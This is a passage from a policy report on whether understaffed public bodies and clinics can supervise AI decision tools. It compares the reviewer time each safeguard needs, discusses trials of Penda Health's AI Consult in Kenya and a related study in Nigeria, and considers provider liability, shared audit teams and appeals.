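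If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs, reviewers would have 1,140 extra cases a month, which would take 570 hours to review in full. A simple program may be better for checking the payslip totals, since it won't make the same mistakes as a language model.

### How much capacity each safeguard assumes

The table starts with the safeguards that need the least reviewer time. The hours are for the benefits office, which has 2,400 hours a month.

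| Safeguard | Reviewer time | What else it needs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | None beyond the audit | Someone with the power to stop, and a plan for afterwards | Field evidence for stopping; reasoning for preset thresholds |
| Second AI as checker | None until it raises a flag | Technical staff and a sufficiently different system | Experiment on shared errors; simulation for food aid |
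| Seeded test cases | 10 hours a month for 50 cases | Realistic fake files | Field use in airports; one accidental field test in child welfare |
| Joint test before launch | 420 hours, once | Past cases with known answers | Reasoning, supported by experiments |
| Random audit sample | 75 to 229 hours a month | Skilled auditors | Field use in food aid; statistical theory |
| Selective review | Whatever the office has | A tested way to choose cases | Simulation |
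| Cap on volume | Whatever the office has | Legal power to make people wait, or a limit on the software's adverse actions | Theory and simulation |
| One-way automation | 3,120 hours if the software approves 48% | Reliable data, and staff to follow up missing replies | Field evidence from Medicaid |

The safeguards near the top take little reviewer time because they mostly produce information. An office that adopted only those would know how badly it was doing but would still send out most of the errors. Gathering the information also leaves less time for ordinary reviews. If the office spent about 300 hours a month on a full audit and on preparing and reviewing 50 planted cases, it would have time for 4,200 full reviews instead of 4,800. With good risk scores, the 600 cases it gave up would be the least suspicious of the selected ones, so it would catch at most about 42 fewer errors a month.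 Finding out whether the scores and the reviewers are any good seems worth that loss.

The clinic with a single clinical officer can't make the same tradeoff. Auditing 457 consultations at seven minutes each would take 53 hours, more than seven working days, and the officer would be checking their own decisions.

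## Should a body that cannot supervise an AI system use it, and who can supervise in its place?

A clinic with one clinical officer can't audit its own AI system, and most safeguards that suit a large benefits office need staff the clinic doesn't have. The clinic could decline to use the software, but its patients would still depend on one overworked person who also makes mistakes. The decision therefore depends on how good the present service is, how easily the clinic could correct a mistake, and whether somebody else can check the system.

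### Proof before use

Green's proposal for institutional oversight puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must win public approval for a written report before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The report must first show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because greater accuracy would not make them acceptable. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little judgement largely by itself, while an untrustworthy one would have no role in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

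The agency must then show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests quick experiments with lay volunteers to find obvious problems, followed by laboratory tests with the practitioners who would use the algorithm and a plan to monitor them afterwards. Until an agency proves otherwise, policymakers should assume that human review is ineffective.

Green's local model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at an open meeting. State and federal agencies would instead publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they do with new regulations.

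This approach suits irreversible decisions, because testing the system after launch means testing it on the people it may harm. It still lets weak institutions automate some decisions. A short-staffed office could renew Medicaid coverage from reliable income data without having someone read every file, but it could not use an untested reviewer as its reason for trusting an unproven system.

The main difficulty is producing the evidence. Testing reviewers and software together would take the imagined benefits office 420 hours. The clinic couldn't run such a test, and results from one officer would prove little anyway. If every deployer had to produce its own evidence, the rule would exclude the smallest bodies however good the software was. They could rely on tests done elsewhere, but Green cites research showing that practitioners' responses to algorithms depend on local details. Public approval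 is also weaker protection for unpopular groups. People on benefits are a minority of voters, and a council may readily approve a system that treats them harshly.

### Compared with what?

Human officials already make many wrong decisions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 44% for SNAP refusals and 20% to 40% for the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system. The 44% may include households that didn't qualify but whose refusals had a procedural fault, such as a misleading notice. USDA (2026) reports a SNAP payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The anti-hunger charity Feeding America (2026) links these errors to outdated technology and staff shortages. Banning AI until review is proven to work would leave applicants with a service that often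 fails.

But a fair comparison must include other ways to improve the service, as Magesh and colleagues' own trial shows. Eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims wrote follow-up questions for 200 old cases. In some weeks they had an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions, and in others they worked alone. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

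All eight officials called the tool useful, but it didn't improve the average quality of their questions. It saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, so a manager who made only that comparison might have bought it.

However, the reviewers also preferred the questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial over the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials had no backlog to clear and saw the relevant facts on one screen. They may also have been more skilled than average, or more careful because they were in a trial. The agency might therefore have gotten much of the improvement by giving its staff more time and a better display. Each comparison included only about 100 pairs. The tool seemed to help two officials whose unaided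 work was weaker, so it may reduce differences between officials even if it doesn't raise the average.

### AI advice where doctors are scarce

The case for AI should be strongest where there are few experts. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, relies mainly on clinical officers and has given them AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

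AI Consult reads the officer's notes at each stage of a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The officer may ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, though they don't have to follow its advice. This partly reverses the usual arrangement, because the officer makes a plan and the software checks it, but the officer must still decide whether the software is right.

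*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. A random half of the clinicians at each clinic had AI Consult. Doctors who didn't know which group a clinician belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

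A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool affected patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group did slightly better, but the result was still compatible with no effect, since the estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

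Experts did rate diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool. It cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The trial found no harm from the AI but was too small to rule out rare harms or rare benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her notice signs of an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

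The officers did not separate good advice from bad very well. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts thought the officer's response was justified in 284. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses concerned good advice, so the officers' main error was probably following too little of it.

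Officers also followed some of the tool's harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool. It found harmful recommendations in 115, and officers had fully or partly adopted 67 of these. But in 118 records, the tool had reduced a risk in the officer's own notes. These counts favour the tool, but they don't account for differences in severity, such as between a wrong dose and a missed diagnosis. Follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient.

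A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on judging such tools from medical notes alone. At two clinics in Kano, 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading AI feedback. A doctor then examined the same patient and later assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

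The clearest gains at Penda also came from experts reading notes, so some of those gains may reflect better record-keeping. In Rwanda, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from community health workers and compared answers from five AI models with those of local clinicians (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 2026). They found that the AI answers scored higher and cost over 500 times less each. But answering a written question is much easier than treating a patient whose history is incomplete.

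These studies support cautious use at Penda, but not a general claim that AI helps most where experts are scarce. Penda also has more capacity than many clinics, including electronic records and a quality team. Before it used AI, Penda introduced simple computerised reminders alongside other improvements, and staff adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic that can't supervise AI could start with something similar, but many such clinics may get AI first. The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI are investing $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda.

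### Matching the use to the capacity

A third position would let an institution use AI only for tasks where the institution has shown that it can find and correct mistakes. Canada's federal government already applies part of this idea through its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department scores each system from level 1 to level 4, based partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible, and the level determines which safeguards the system needs. An older version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

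The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer, as some American agencies have tried to do. But a system's impact level only measures what could go wrong. It doesn't measure whether the department has enough staff to deal with it.

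A rule based on capacity would add that second test. The table shows how it might work for the imagined benefits office with 20 reviewers.

| Use of the software | Likely harm from a mistake | What the office should show first | Could this office do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft requests for missing documents | An unnecessary letter | A person follows up before silence ends a claim | Yes, if staff can follow up |
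| Approve straightforward applications | Mostly overpayments | Random audits find few errors | Yes, if it spends 75 hours or more a month on audits |
| Recommend holding a payment | A family goes without money | Reviewers catch most mistakes and can release payments quickly | Up to 4,800 cases a month, if tests confirm this |
| Accuse people of fraud | Debt, penalties and lasting distress | Full investigation, tested reviewers and a working appeal | Not without evidence from such tests |

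Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on the institution. Magesh and colleagues note that in 2017 injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for decisions on their disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. The law allowed refusals to be reversed, but any correction would have come too late for those who died. An office that takes years to fix an error should have to meet the standard for irreversible decisions, even if another office could safely use the same software because it corrects errors within a week.

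A graded rule is easier for poor institutions to meet than a requirement for full proof, because they can begin with low-risk uses. It could still keep them from using AI for medical advice, which may be the use they need most. For a clinic with no doctor, waiting for perfect evidence can also cause irreversible harm. One compromise is to let software suggest an extra test or a hospital referral but not cancel one, which reduces the danger without removing it. In Kano, AI feedback led health workers to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections to their written plans for patients whose laboratory results were negative. These plans were only for the study, but in everyday care patients or clinics would have to pay for such tests.

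Matching use to capacity seems the most defensible of the three positions. It can take into account how bad the current service is without justifying every promised improvement. But someone outside the institution has to measure its capacity to supervise, because an institution that has already bought the software has a reason to overstate that capacity.

### What can the provider take on?

There is a good case for giving duties to whoever can prevent a harm most easily, and for software faults that is usually the provider. When many Penda clinicians started using AI Consult at once, the software became so slow that its advice often came too late. In earlier testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off another, which trapped the user in a series of pop-ups. A clinical officer could have noticed both problems but not fixed them. Engineers needed to fix each one only once for all the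 clinics.

A law or contract could require the provider to test the system with staff like the deployer's, under the same time limits, and to state how many minutes a proper check takes. It could also require the provider to share known errors, warn deployers before changing the underlying model and help them continue working if the system has to stop. Small clinics can't easily negotiate such terms, so a health ministry could write one standard contract for all of them. Legislators could go further and impose the duties directly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights supports this approach in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), objecting that UK law mainly burdens AI's users and not its designers.

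Providers can't take over everything, because they don't control how many patients are waiting or whether a manager punishes overrides. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. Banks worries that a confident AI answer makes professionals less likely to ask a colleague. The essay doesn't test its theory, but it identifies a real problem for an officer who has no colleague to ask.

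### One team for many small bodies

A central team could monitor many clinics that can't monitor themselves. Penda's quality team is the closest working example, though it supervises branches of one company rather than separate institutions. The team can see, for more than 8,000 AI responses a day, what clinicians wrote, how the software responded and what the final notes contained.

The team tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those for whom the software ran silently. The team concluded that clinicians were ignoring good advice, so it arranged coaching by colleagues and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share then fell substantially. Over the study, the proportion of visits that triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests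 that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. An officer looking at a single patient could not have discovered this pattern.

But clinicians score better on the team's measure when they agree with the software. About 4% of the red alerts that experts later examined were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who rightly ignored one of those would get a worse score. A shared team should therefore check some of the ignored alerts before it treats them as failures.

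Sharing an audit greatly reduces the work for each institution. If 20 single-officer clinics used the same software and shared an audit of 457 consultations, each would contribute about 23. At seven minutes per consultation, the audit would take less than three hours per clinic instead of 53, and the officers wouldn't have to check their own work. The audit could reveal a fault in the shared software, but it would provide little information about any one clinic, because with an error rate of 5% the auditors would expect to find only about one error in 23 cases.

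The Kano study also suggests that a remote team shouldn't rely on notes alone. The team could phone patients or send a doctor to examine some in person, although Penda's follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Officers with urgent doubts need someone they can consult during the visit. The community clinic in Kano has a doctor available by telemedicine at all times.

Governments already share some of this supervision. Magesh and colleagues describe federal and state teams that check a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments must consult at least one expert on a system at impact level 2 or 3, and should consult more as the level rises. Expert review before launch can find a bad design, but it can't replace checks on how staff use the system afterwards.

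### Can the people affected catch the mistakes?

Applicants often have information that both the software and the reviewer lack, such as when a job ended. They can use it only if they learn of the decision and the reasons for it in time to object. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* helps applicants learn of decisions by requiring notice before an automated decision and publication of the impact assessment before a system goes live.

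Good figures on how many people appeal against AI-assisted benefit decisions, and how many win, are hard to find. Robodebt suggests that few may appeal, since most people in its pilots never responded to the letters. A simple calculation shows why appeals can't correct most errors. The hurried reviewers at the benefits office miss 360 errors a month. If half of those errors hurt applicants, and one in ten of these 180 people appeals and wins, appeals correct 18 errors and leave 342. Appeals are no remedy for overpayments, because people don't appeal against those they haven't noticed and few report those they have.

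An office might mistake the small number of appeals for a sign that most people are satisfied, or a high success rate among them for the error rate of all its decisions. It could learn more by contacting a random sample of people who didn't appeal and checking their cases. Appeals also need staff, so an office that relies on them instead of reviewing decisions still has to do part of the work later, while the applicant waits.

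Journalists, campaigners, ombudsmen and courts can find problems that affect many people, and they helped expose or end several of the systems described earlier. But they usually act after the harm is done. Seven years after Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings, the state's highest court ruled that people wrongly accused could seek damages. An ombudsman can also reach the wrong conclusion if officials hide the facts, as happened with Robodebt. Public registers would help outsiders more if they listed how long reviewers spend on a case and how many test errors they catch, since journalists may now have to wait for a lawsuit to get those numbers.

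### Who pays when supervision fails?

The clinic might pay a company for doctors to check its AI's advice remotely, but it can't easily tell whether the doctors read it. Bauer models a possible solution, in which the company promises a large payment if its work fails. A company with capable reviewers would rarely have to pay, so it could afford this promise when a company without them could not.

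The promise must be large because clients can't always prove a failure. If the loss is v and the chance of proving it is θ, the payment must be at least v/θ to compensate the client on average. Bauer writes that chance as

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ).

Here θ₀ is the basic chance of proof, ξ is how far the AI and the tool that checks it rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors they have in common. Shared errors make a failure harder to prove because the checking tool may repeat the AI's mistake.

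Suppose a failure costs the clinic $10,000, and the chance of proving it would be 80% without shared errors but is 60% with them. The company must then promise to pay at least $16,667. It needs enough money or insurance to cover that, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment 1.67 times the actual loss.

Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer supposes that courts could treat the upkeep of real human oversight as such an interest. But they would recognise it only if promises already helped clients identify capable companies, and promises can do that only if courts enforce large ones. In the model, the multiple m that courts enforce must therefore satisfy

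m = 1 + λF(m).

F(m) is the share of cases in which a multiple of m is large enough to identify capable companies, and λ is the largest addition to the actual loss that courts would accept. One solution is always m = 1, where courts enforce only the actual loss and no promise works as a signal. If λ is high enough, there is also a stable solution with larger promises, and a tipping point between the two. Bauer puts the tipping point for England at 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew for long enough that companies could no longer cover that much, the market would return to m = 1 and stay there even after insurance returned. Insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so the risk is not purely theoretical.

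A proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics, but that doesn't show that courts behave this way. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as such an interest. Bauer also chose the numbers from legal sources and an earlier model instead of estimating them from court decisions. Lawyers could avoid the trap by making the payment part of the basic bargain, and the cost to society would then be no more than the cost of drafting. The model covers penalties in contracts, not fines from regulators, so the results don't show whether higher fines would improve oversight. The payment would also go to the clinic, which might not pass it on to the patient. Bauer discloses running a compliance advisory firm.

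Public law will fill only part of this gap. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states must put new EU rules on product liability into national law by 9 December 2026. These rules require companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. They are more likely to help an injured patient than a family wrongly refused food aid, because product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property.

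Without clear rules, the person closest to a mistake can end up taking the blame, a problem known as the "moral crumple zone". Green describes a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would still hold staff responsible for their own conduct, but would not let leaders blame them for failing at a task that nobody had shown they could do.

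If the law makes a small clinic pay for every AI error, an injured patient may receive little because the clinic has no money, and the AI provider has less reason to improve its software. If the provider has to pay, it may stop selling to small clinics or charge them more. A government or donor that wants AI in these clinics could cover part of the provider's liability, but it should then require the provider to fund independent checks and share the results.
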